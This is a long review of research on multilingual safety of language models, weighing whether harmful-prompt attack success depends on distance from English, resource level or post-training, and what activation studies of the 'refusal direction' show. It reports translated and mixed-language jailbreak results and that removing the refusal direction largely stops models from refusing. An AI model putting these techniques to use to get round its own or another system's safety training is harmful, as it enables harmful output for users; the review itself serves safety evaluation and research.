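### Eight assistants and thirteen languages

In *Além da Distância Linguística* (2026), da Silva and Westphall tested eight assistants, two each for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. Before they had any results, they labelled the assistant in each pair that was older or had less documented safety training "weak" and the other "strong". They then sent each assistant about 310 harmful prompts in each of 13 languages.

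Meta's NLLB translated the prompts and then translated the replies into English for the StrongREJECT judge, which scored each reply from 0 to 1. Any score above 0 counted as a success, which is a low threshold.

Da Silva and Westphall measured distance from the assistant's own language, not from English, and expected attacks to succeed more often in more distant languages. The last column below gives the rank correlation between distance and attack success, which should be positive if they were right.

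| Assistant | Label | Success in own language | Success in the other 12 | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B (Portuguese) | Weak | 92.0% | 60.4% | −0.53 |
| Sabiá-3 (Portuguese) | Strong | 5.4% | 8.2% | +0.52 |
| LLaMAntino-2 (Italian) | Weak | 67.1% | 49.6% | −0.72 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (Italian) | Strong | 8.3% | 10.6% | +0.16 |
| GPT-SW3 (Swedish) | Weak | 59.4% | 24.0% | −0.68 |
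| AI Sweden Llama-3 (Swedish) | Strong | 72.6% | 33.4% | −0.56 |
| BgGPT-7B (Bulgarian) | Weak | 90.4% | 73.3% | −0.36 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B (Bulgarian) | Strong | 9.0% | 10.8% | +0.42 |

Five of the eight correlations are negative. All eight keep the same sign when recalculated from the published rates without each assistant's own language, which is at a distance of zero and could have determined the result.

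Da Silva and Westphall also asked whether post-training specialisation was a better explanation than distance. They approximated specialisation with a score based on BELEBELE, a multiple-choice reading test available in many languages. The score gives equal weight to the assistant's accuracy in a language and how often its answers there match those it gives in its own language. This measures competence, so an assistant could score well without any safety training in the language.

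Their main regression puts the two explanations side by side:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{1-P(\text{unsafe})} = \alpha + \delta_M + \beta_1\, z(\text{distance}) + \beta_2\, z(\text{specialisation}) + u_k + u_L$$

The term $\delta_M$ is the general level of assistant $M$, while $u_k$ and $u_L$ allow for prompts and languages that are unusually risky or safe for every assistant. The $z$ means that distance and specialisation are both measured in standard deviations. Da Silva and Westphall expected $\beta_1$ to be positive and $\beta_2$ to be negative, but found the opposite signs.

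| Assistants in the regression | $\beta_1$, distance | Odds multiplied by | $\beta_2$, specialisation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.117 | 0.89 | 1.135 | 3.11 |
| Four weak | −0.273 | 0.76 | 0.334 | 1.40 |
| Four strong | −0.277 | 0.76 | 0.708 | 2.03 |

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, an increase of one standard deviation in distance from English lowers that to about 18%, while the same increase in specialisation raises it to about 44%. Specialisation is therefore the stronger predictor, but its effect is the opposite of what was expected. Da Silva and Westphall conclude that risk depends mainly on the individual system, and that testers should not choose languages by distance alone.

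They had also required the slope for distance to keep its sign within each pair. They conclude that one of the four pairs, the Swedish one, kept the expected sign. But both of its slopes are negative, so no pair supports the hypothesis.

### Why the sign changes from one assistant to another

The five assistants with negative correlations complied with most harmful requests in their own language. Their success rates in Swahili were only 3% to 13%, probably because they couldn't write useful Swahili. For these assistants, specialisation and success were positively correlated (0.59 to 0.86).

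The other three refused nearly everything in their own language and did worst in Swahili, with success rates of 36%, 41% and 18%. Their correlations between specialisation and success were all negative, from −0.07 to −0.67. Incompetence in another language limits the harm from an assistant that mostly complies in its own language, but it seems to go with weaker refusals in an assistant that refuses nearly everything in its own. A single coefficient for all eight assistants averages these opposite relations, and the five with negative correlations probably dominate it because their success rates vary most between languages.

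The value of 3.11 therefore isn't evidence that learning a language makes a model less safe, and da Silva and Westphall don't claim it is. Atil and colleagues found the opposite relation in other models, with lower unsafe rates where accuracy was higher.

Some of the distances also look wrong. Portuguese is slightly closer to Bulgarian (0.38) than to Spanish (0.39), and Norwegian is farther from Italian (0.59) than Arabic is (0.54). Errors like these would make any real link between distance and safety look weaker. Tokenization also complicates the comparison. GPT-SW3 splits Ukrainian into 3.5 times as many tokens as Swedish. Attacks in Ukrainian succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 23% in Italian, which is slightly farther from Swedish. The coefficient for distance stayed negative when da Silva and Westphall controlled for token counts.

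### Distance from English in the same data

English may be a better point to measure distance from than the assistants' own languages. Developers often build specialised assistants on general models whose safety training was mostly in English, so refusals might weaken as languages get further from English. Sabiá-3 and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA fit this idea in one respect, since attacks on them succeeded only 1% of the time in English, less often than in Portuguese or Italian.

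In four models tested by Da Silva and Westphall, a language's distance from English has almost no rank correlation with success. For an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested for comparison, the correlation is 0.13 over the 12 other languages, or −0.14 without Swahili. For Sabiá-3, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B, it lies between −0.13 and 0.14. Da Silva and Westphall published the distances, but these correlations are not in their paper.

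Danish is the closest of the 12 languages to English (a distance of 0.37), yet 13% of the attacks on Llama in Danish succeeded. Russian is the second most distant (0.50), after Swahili, and 8% of the attacks in Russian succeeded. However, all the languages except Danish and Swahili are between 0.41 and 0.50 from English, so the data would reveal an effect of distance only if it were fairly strong.

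### Why a simple correlation can't divide the blame

Even a strong correlation with distance would have been hard to interpret, because languages far from English also tend to have less text online and more often use a non-Latin script. Zhou and colleagues point out that translating whole prompts changes language and resource level together.

A partial correlation is the standard attempt to separate two such causes. If $d$ is distance, $s$ is scarcity of text and $u$ is the unsafe rate, the correlation between distance and the unsafe rate with scarcity held constant is

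$$r_{du \cdot s} = \frac{r_{du} - r_{ds}\,r_{us}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ds}^2)(1-r_{us}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsafe rate correlates at 0.6 with distance and 0.7 with scarcity, and that distance and scarcity correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation with the unsafe rate is then 0.09 for distance, controlling for scarcity, and 0.46 for scarcity, controlling for distance. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.7 would swap these results, so a difference of 0.1 between the original correlations determines which factor seems to explain nearly everything.

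With only ten languages, chance could easily change whether distance or resource level appears to be the better predictor. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Adding prompts doesn't help, because a thousand prompts in ten languages still give only ten combinations of distance and resource level. Adding script as a third cause makes the effects even harder to separate.

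The Brazilian design partly avoids this problem because the assistants have four different home languages. Danish has the same amount of text online whichever assistant receives the prompt, but its distance is 0.25 from Swedish and 0.50 from Portuguese. In a second regression, da Silva and Westphall gave every language its own fixed level, which removes the effect of whatever is constant about the language, including its web share and script. Distance from the assistant's home language still had a slightly negative effect (odds multiplied by 0.89). This method could not test distance from English, because each language has only one such distance and its fixed level would absorb it.

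Da Silva and Westphall also rule out collinearity because distance and specialisation hardly overlap. They are right about those two variables, but they didn't check resource level.

### Studies that credit or blame distance

Shukla and colleagues write that safety weakens as languages get farther from English. They compare their results for Indian languages with Derner and Batistič's earlier results for French, Spanish and German. Refusal rates were above 80% in the European languages and between 21% and 44% in the Indian ones. But the refusal rate for English was 82.7% in the earlier study and only 39.3% in the later one, so most of the gap comes from differences between the two experiments. In Shukla and colleagues' own data, models refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English.

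Among the Indian languages tested, the rate of harmful replies didn't follow ancestry either. Hindi and Gujarati are both Indo-Aryan, which makes them distant relatives of English, while Kannada is Dravidian and unrelated to it. Yet harmful replies were about equally common in Gujarati and Kannada, and much rarer in Hindi.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages with 14 harmful requests in each. The benchmark's measure is the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

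$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. Refusal was about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. For Yoruba the formula gives 0.39, but Faruna reports 0.35, which is simply 0.90 minus 0.55. The other published values are also plain differences.

LSR doesn't measure distance from English, but it tests Yoruba and Igala, which are closely related and so probably about equally far from English. Igala has far less text online, and its refusal rate was 20 points lower, which suggests that resource level, rather than distance, explains the gap. But 20 points is only about three requests out of 14. The comparison with English is weaker still, because the English requests were blunt while the African-language ones were framed as history, folklore or fiction. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by English key phrases,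 so a polite refusal in Igala could have been counted as compliance.

*Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on 55 languages but tested most of them only in mixtures, where the words of one question came from several languages and the model had to answer in the same mixture. On GPT-4o, 8% to 18% of replies were unsafe when all four languages in a mixture belonged to one branch of Indo-European (Germanic, Romance or Slavic), and 27% to 31% were unsafe when the branches were mixed. This shows that a mixture of unlike languages is harder to handle safely. It provides little evidence about distance from English, since a mixture of Danish, Portuguese, Spanish and Lithuanian reached 27% without containing any language especially far from English.

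Song and colleagues also compared mixtures by morphology (how languages build words) and again found the highest average rates when the types were mixed. Their labels make this result hard to trust. They give Finnish as an example of an agglutinative language, one that strings separate endings together, but use it in their "fusional" mixtures. They class Polish as extremely low-resource, although it is well represented on the web, and wrongly place Irish and Greek outside the Indo-European family.

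### Pairs of languages that could settle it

The table pairs languages with roughly similar resource levels but different distances from English, which is more informative than a correlation over a mixed set of languages. The Brazilian figures are averages over Llama, Sabiá-3, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B.

| Closer language | Farther language | Unsafe, closer | Unsafe, farther | Source |
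|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | Swahili | 69.4% | 62.3% | Marx and Dunaiski, automated conversations |
| Danish | Finnish | 9.5% | 17.3% | da Silva and Westphall |
| Danish | Korean | 5.0% | 10.8% | Song and colleagues, GPT-3.5 |
| Danish | Korean | 2.5% | 1.7% | Song and colleagues, GPT-4o |
| Gujarati | Kannada | 22.0% | 21.1% | Shukla and colleagues |

Afrikaans and Swahili are the best-matched pair, with the same web share and script. Afrikaans, which is closer to English, was less safe, but the test used persistent multi-turn attacks, which tend to work best in languages where the model is most fluent. Danish and Finnish also share a script, and Finnish, which is farther from English, was less safe. But Finnish accounted for 20 of the 48 translations that da Silva and Westphall discarded as faulty, and the Finnish translations they kept may also have been worse than the Danish ones.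 The gap for Korean is seven replies out of 120 on GPT-3.5 and one reply in the opposite direction on GPT-4o.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) tested Afrikaans alongside Korean, Bengali, Nepali, Thai and Chinese. This would make a good comparison, but some of the paper's main results are averages over all six languages.

Japanese and Korean are distant from English but well resourced. If only the amount of text mattered, Japanese should be about as safe as German. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Japanese, Korean and Swahili did particularly badly on jailbreaks with at least one of two models, with only about half of the replies acceptable. Llama-3.1-8B also refused unusually few requests in Japanese and Korean in the 23-language study. But Song and colleagues found unsafe rates in Japanese of 2.0% for GPT-3.5 and 0.8% for GPT-4o, almost the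 same as in English. So only some models are less safe in these languages, and the reason could be script as easily as grammar.

Results are just as irregular for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), multi-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Flash worked better in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while those on Qwen3-Next worked less well in Hindi and Telugu than in English.

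The reverse case, a language close to English with little text, would be the most revealing. Scots and Frisian are the obvious candidates, but none of the studies discussed so far tested either one alone. Several tested Scottish Gaelic, but that is a Celtic language, not Scots. Song and colleagues included Frisian in a mixture with Dutch, German and Luxembourgish, which had an unsafe rate of 10.8% on GPT-4o. A mixture of French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish had about the same rate (10.9%), even though Frisian and Luxembourgish have little text. This faintly suggests that closeness can make up for scarce text, but the same Romance mixture scored 13.5% in another of their tests, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful here.

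Nigerian Pidgin comes closest to testing this, because it takes most of its vocabulary from English but has little support in language technology. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Pidgin and Yoruba, and native speakers judged the replies. For most models, attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages than in English, so a shared vocabulary doesn't seem to have been enough for safety to carry over fully. The largest gap with English was 23 points, for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba.

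Most models understood the Yoruba prompts poorly, which kept success rates down, so the raw rates don't give a fair comparison with Pidgin. They therefore don't establish that Yoruba is less safe because it is farther from English. Pidgin also differs from English much more in grammar than in vocabulary. URIEL+ compares grammar and sounds, not words, so it may not place Pidgin especially close to English, even if a model recognises most of the words in a harmful request.

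## What happens inside a model when refusal fails in a low-resource language?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, the reply doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To tell the two apart, researchers examine the numbers the model computes before it writes its first word. They can do this only with open models, so most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

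### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its *activations*. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token after each one. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole request.

To find the *harmfulness direction*, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the last token's activations at one layer, and average each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

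$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_H$ is the average for harmful requests, $\mu_N$ is the average for harmless ones, and the bars mean the length of the difference. The *harmfulness score* of a request $x$ with activations $h(x)$ is

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in $v$ and adding up the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the average harmless one scores −0.2.

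These scores matter because the direction affects what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed, in English, that removing the direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Many researchers therefore call it the refusal direction.

Describing refusal as a single direction in a model's activations is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that their directions differed. However, pushing a model's activations along any of these directions had much the same effect.

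Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. Chat software adds markers after a request to show that the user has finished, and the model reads these before it replies. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the markers in three models. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the models answered grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

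The main studies of low-resource languages mostly measure activations after the markers, so their "harmfulness" scores probably mix the model's recognition of harm with its inclination to refuse.

### Shifted scores and blurred scores

If refusal depends on whether this score passes a threshold, as in the earlier bell-curve example, the refusal rate could fall either because all the scores shift down together or because the scores of harmful and harmless requests move closer together. The table uses invented bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.5. AUC is the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one.

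| | English | Shifted language | Blurred language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Harmful requests refused | 93% | 31% | 31% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Refused with the threshold midway, harmful / harmless | 98% / 2% | 98% / 2% | 69% / 31% |

The model refuses 31% of harmful requests in each of the other two languages, but for different reasons. In the shifted language, it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones as well as it does in English, so a lower threshold would solve the problem. In the blurred language, any threshold low enough for the model to refuse most harmful requests would also make it refuse many harmless ones. AUC distinguishes the two cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

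### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues, who built PolyRefuse, attribute these failures to a blurred distinction between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model. They first tested whether the refusal direction extracted from English prompts also controls refusal in 13 other languages. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in every language in which the models normally refuse reliably. Directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The directions were also roughly parallel, so these languages seem to share one refusal mechanism.

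Yoruba partly shared the English refusal direction, although the models refused far less often in Yoruba to begin with. Removing the English direction raised the share of Yoruba requests that Gemma-2-9B answered from 57% to 87%, and strengthening it cut the share to 28%.

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why requests get through. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate, using the silhouette score. For one request it is

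$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to requests in the same group and $b$ is the average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| Average silhouette score | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
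| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Harmful and harmless requests separate best in English in all three models, as Wang and colleagues expected. But in Llama and Qwen, they separate better in Yoruba than in German, Thai or Chinese, even though both models refuse far more often in those three languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight group, which raises the silhouette score without putting them farther from the harmless ones. If so, the score can't show that poor separation causes the failures.

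They also found that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the harmless group and the refused group. Moving them towards the refused group made the models refuse nearly all of them. This fits a shift and blurring equally well, because a request between the groups also has a lower harmfulness score.

### Scores that separate but fall short

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that refusal fails because harmful requests' scores along a direction inside the model shift downward. The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages they studied. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the rest, including languages in which the models had largely stopped refusing. In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource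 languages, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses.

The team then strengthened the signal by adding the direction to the activations. Refusal returned in many low-resource languages, and lower tiers needed a larger addition than higher ones, as expected from a shift. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models had recognised the harm, because adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. The result shows that the refusal mechanism still works in Khmer, whether or not the model recognised the request as harmful.

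A selective version of the test is more convincing. The team trained a small classifier on the models' activations, using data from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They strengthened the signal when the classifier flagged a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The classifier's only input was the activations, so they must have contained information the models weren't using.

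The failures that remained differed by model.

| Harmful requests still not refused | The classifier missed them | Flagged, but still not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 94% | 6% |
| Llama | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen | 32% | 68% |

Qwen in Amharic is an extreme case. The classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, yet Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests after the team had flagged them and strengthened the signal. Low scores therefore can't be the only obstacle. Some of Qwen's replies may have been garbled Amharic, which the judge counted as non-refusal.

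The paper's title claims more than an AUC of 0.85 can support. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.85 means that the groups' averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 in the English example above. Even the best threshold would put about 23% of each group on the wrong side. In languages with an AUC near 0.85, the groups' scores have shifted and also overlap much more.

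A pure shift should lower refusal rates for harmless requests, but these rates rose in low-resource languages. Errors by the judge could account for most of the rise, since it mislabeled 6.8% of non-refusals as refusals in the team's check. The rates may therefore not help decide between the accounts.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The 23-language study took its harmless requests from Alpaca, and they differ from the harmful ones in topic, tone and length. A model could use these differences to separate the two without detecting what makes a request harmful. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested how much this matters.

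Balani and Panda made an easy and a hard comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. For each, they trained a classifier on English activations from 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, then applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The easy comparison sets AdvBench requests against Alpaca instructions. The hard one uses XSTest, whose harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, resemble harmful ones. Prompt length alone distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.69 on the easy comparison and 0.53 on the hard one.

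| AUC | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Chinese | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
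| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the average drop from the easy comparison to the hard one was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The order was the same in Aya. Amharic fell almost to chance in both models. For Swahili in Qwen, even the best threshold would mean refusing roughly 29% of the harmless look-alikes to catch 71% of the harmful requests, again assuming bell curves.

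This is a serious objection to the claim that recognition survives in low-resource languages, but the experiment has weaknesses. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, so milder or less direct harmful requests could explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda also describe their 200 harmful prompts as safe requests written to look unsafe. This is probably a mistake, since their numbers match XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

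Translation quality is a bigger worry. Balani and Panda checked it by back-translation and found that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same. Telugu's drop was five to ten times as large as the other two, so they conclude that translation quality can't explain the difference. But a program that translates "kill the lights" word for word may turn it back into perfect English, even if a Telugu reader would see a sentence about killing. XSTest has many such phrases, so back-translation is a poor check on these prompts.

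The link to resource level is also uncertain. Balani and Panda studied nine languages, three of them low-resource. After they controlled for translation quality, a language's resource tier still predicted the drop, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models. When they also controlled for the number of tokens per word, the correlation fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant.

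In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues had already used better-matched harmless prompts, replacing the harmful phrase in each request with a harmless one and keeping the structure and length. In all three models, their classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3 but came close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. They conclude that models usually recognise harm in Tier 3 but don't produce a strong enough refusal signal, while in the lowest tier they can fail to recognise it.

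Swahili shows why the two studies differ. *Minionese* places it in Tier 3, where Qwen's AUC was at least 0.85, but Balani and Panda got 0.786 for Swahili with the same model. Ifebi and colleagues trained a new classifier in each language, while Balani and Panda reused the English one. Qwen may therefore represent harm in Swahili somewhat differently from English, in a way that an English classifier detects poorly. The prompts also matter. If a phrase about violence is changed to one about peace, a classifier can succeed by learning which words are hostile, and XSTest makes that harder.

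Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction in the activations that distinguishes harm in English and the corresponding direction in other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees for Tier 1 languages and 85 to 90 degrees for Tier 4. With thousands of activations, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the English direction does little to distinguish harm in Tier 4 languages.

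### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues took directions only from languages in which models refuse reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated their procedure with Qwen2.5-14B and three more languages. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, Belarusian is in class 3, like Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after each language's direction was removed.

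| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik.

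Bashkir and Tajik requests had little room for a further rise, so the study also reports the share of the remaining room that each removal closed:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of requests not refused. The paper concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction closed 63% of the room in Belarusian and 30% in English. Something of the shared mechanism is present in Tajik, though the direction captures it poorly.

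Part of the weakness may come from the method. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discard harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse. If the new study kept this step, its Tajik direction could be based on about one in twelve of the harmful requests, and chance would distort it more. The study also compared directions at the layer that works best for English. The Bashkir direction was at a right angle to the English one at that layer, but the two were more alike in later layers. Bad translation may also have contributed, especially in Bashkir, because the author checked the prompts using her knowledge of related or neighbouring languages.

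Separation fell in nearly the same order as refusal. The silhouette score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. This supports the blurring account better than the original PolyRefuse results did. Yoruba's score is much lower than the 0.29 that Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen model, so the measure isn't very stable.

Strengthening the English direction cut the share of requests the model did not refuse from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse even in these languages if the signal is strong enough.

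Results from four African languages are harder to square with a simple shift. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests remains in another language $\ell$:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

where each $r$ is the difference between the average activations, before scaling. The share was below 10% for Twi, Hausa and Amharic in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, and often negative. Swahili kept 27% in Llama but had negative values in the other two. Native speakers had corrected the translations, and rewriting the prompts with local references changed little.

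These shares conflict with the high AUCs in the 23-language study. If the English groups are 4 standard deviations apart and the spread is the same in both languages, a retained share of 10% gives an AUC of 0.61. An AUC of 0.85 would require a share of about 37%. The prompts may explain much of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues used Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky questions, many of which are less blunt than the orders in AdvBench. They also used the same layer number for every model in their main comparison, while the 23-language study chose the most effective layer for each model. Oppong and colleagues did not collect replies, so their results don't show how often these models would have refused.

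### Which account fits which tier

The evidence from mid-resource languages best fits a refusal signal that is too weak. Balani and Panda found that harmful and harmless prompts remained well separated in these languages even when they looked alike, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99, so the models can evidently still recognise harm. The results for Belarusian also fit this explanation. The Belarusian refusal direction controls refusal in English, and strengthening the English direction cut the share of Belarusian requests not refused from about 24% to 1%.

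Both accounts are needed to explain the results in Swahili. Models separate blunt harmful requests from everyday ones almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on Swahili does well, but one trained on English does poorly at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Lowering the threshold would probably restore many refusals but also block a fair number of harmless requests.

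For the lowest-resource languages, weak recognition of harm is the better explanation, at least in some models. Qwen barely distinguishes look-alikes in Amharic, and detection in the late layers approaches chance in Yoruba and Zulu. But a language's low tier doesn't mean that every model recognises harm poorly in it. Gemma refused 73% of harmful Amharic requests and 14% of harmless ones, so it recognised much of the harm, though nobody has yet run the look-alike test on it.

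Gemma's advantage may come from how it organises its activations. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations into many separate features) to find features linked to harmful replies and to particular languages. In Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions in the late layers, where the safety signal is strongest. In Gemma, they stayed mostly separate. A safety signal that depends less on the language of the request might well weaken less in Khmer or Amharic, but the study tested only eight languages, all high- or mid-resource by web share.

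## Does adding training data in a language lower its unsafe rate?

Researchers can test whether more Yoruba data makes a model safer in Yoruba by training two copies of the model on the same data, with extra Yoruba data added for one copy. If both copies answer the same Yoruba prompts and the same judge labels the replies, any difference in unsafe rate beyond chance comes from the extra data. Comparing Yoruba with German can't isolate the effect of training data, because the two languages differ in too many other ways.

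The extra data could be ordinary Yoruba text in pretraining, or examples of safe replies in Yoruba added after pretraining. The amount of each can vary separately, and the two may have opposing effects on the unsafe rate. The rates in this table are invented.

| Unsafe replies in Yoruba | Few safety examples | Many safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | 15% | 12% |
| Much pretraining text | 40% | 3% |

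Adding training text in a language makes the model safer if there are many safety examples, because the model can then learn from them. If there are few, the added text makes it less safe, since it can now interpret harmful requests and write useful answers to them.

### Safety training on Llama 2

In 2024, Shen and colleagues varied how much safety training a model received. They started with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, and a dataset of human preferences between replies. Using NLLB, they translated the dataset into nine languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. They trained the model to imitate good replies in all ten languages (supervised fine-tuning), and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested Meta's official chat version of the same model.

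| Harmful rate | High-resource | Low-resource | Fall, high | Fall, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 20.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 11.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 41.8 points | 23.4 points |

The last row comes from Shen and colleagues, who reported that this kind of training cut harmful output by about 45 percentage points in high-resource languages and 20 in low-resource ones. Faruna cites these figures as percentages and credits them to Deng and colleagues. The published 44.8 for high-resource languages is also slightly wrong. It equals 80.4 minus 35.6, so the team apparently subtracted from the low-resource starting rate, and the other two high-resource falls in their table are 3 points too large for the same reason. More importantly,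 Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data covered, so the row shows that Meta's training helped high-resource languages more but can't show what happens when a developer adds Hausa examples.

Shen and colleagues trained a model themselves to test whether adding data in a language lowers its unsafe rate. Supervised fine-tuning helped the low-resource languages about half as much as the high-resource ones, and training on one low-resource language at a time helped neither group. The base model was almost equally harmful in both groups, so the gap appeared only during safety training, even though the training data was balanced across languages. They infer that the underlying cause is a shortage of pretraining text, which leaves the model unable to learn from safety examples in the low-resource languages.

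The reward model's accuracy supports part of this explanation. Given two replies, the model picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the 50% expected from guessing. Reinforcement learning was therefore rewarding low-resource replies almost at random, which explains why it failed but doesn't show that accurate feedback would have failed too.

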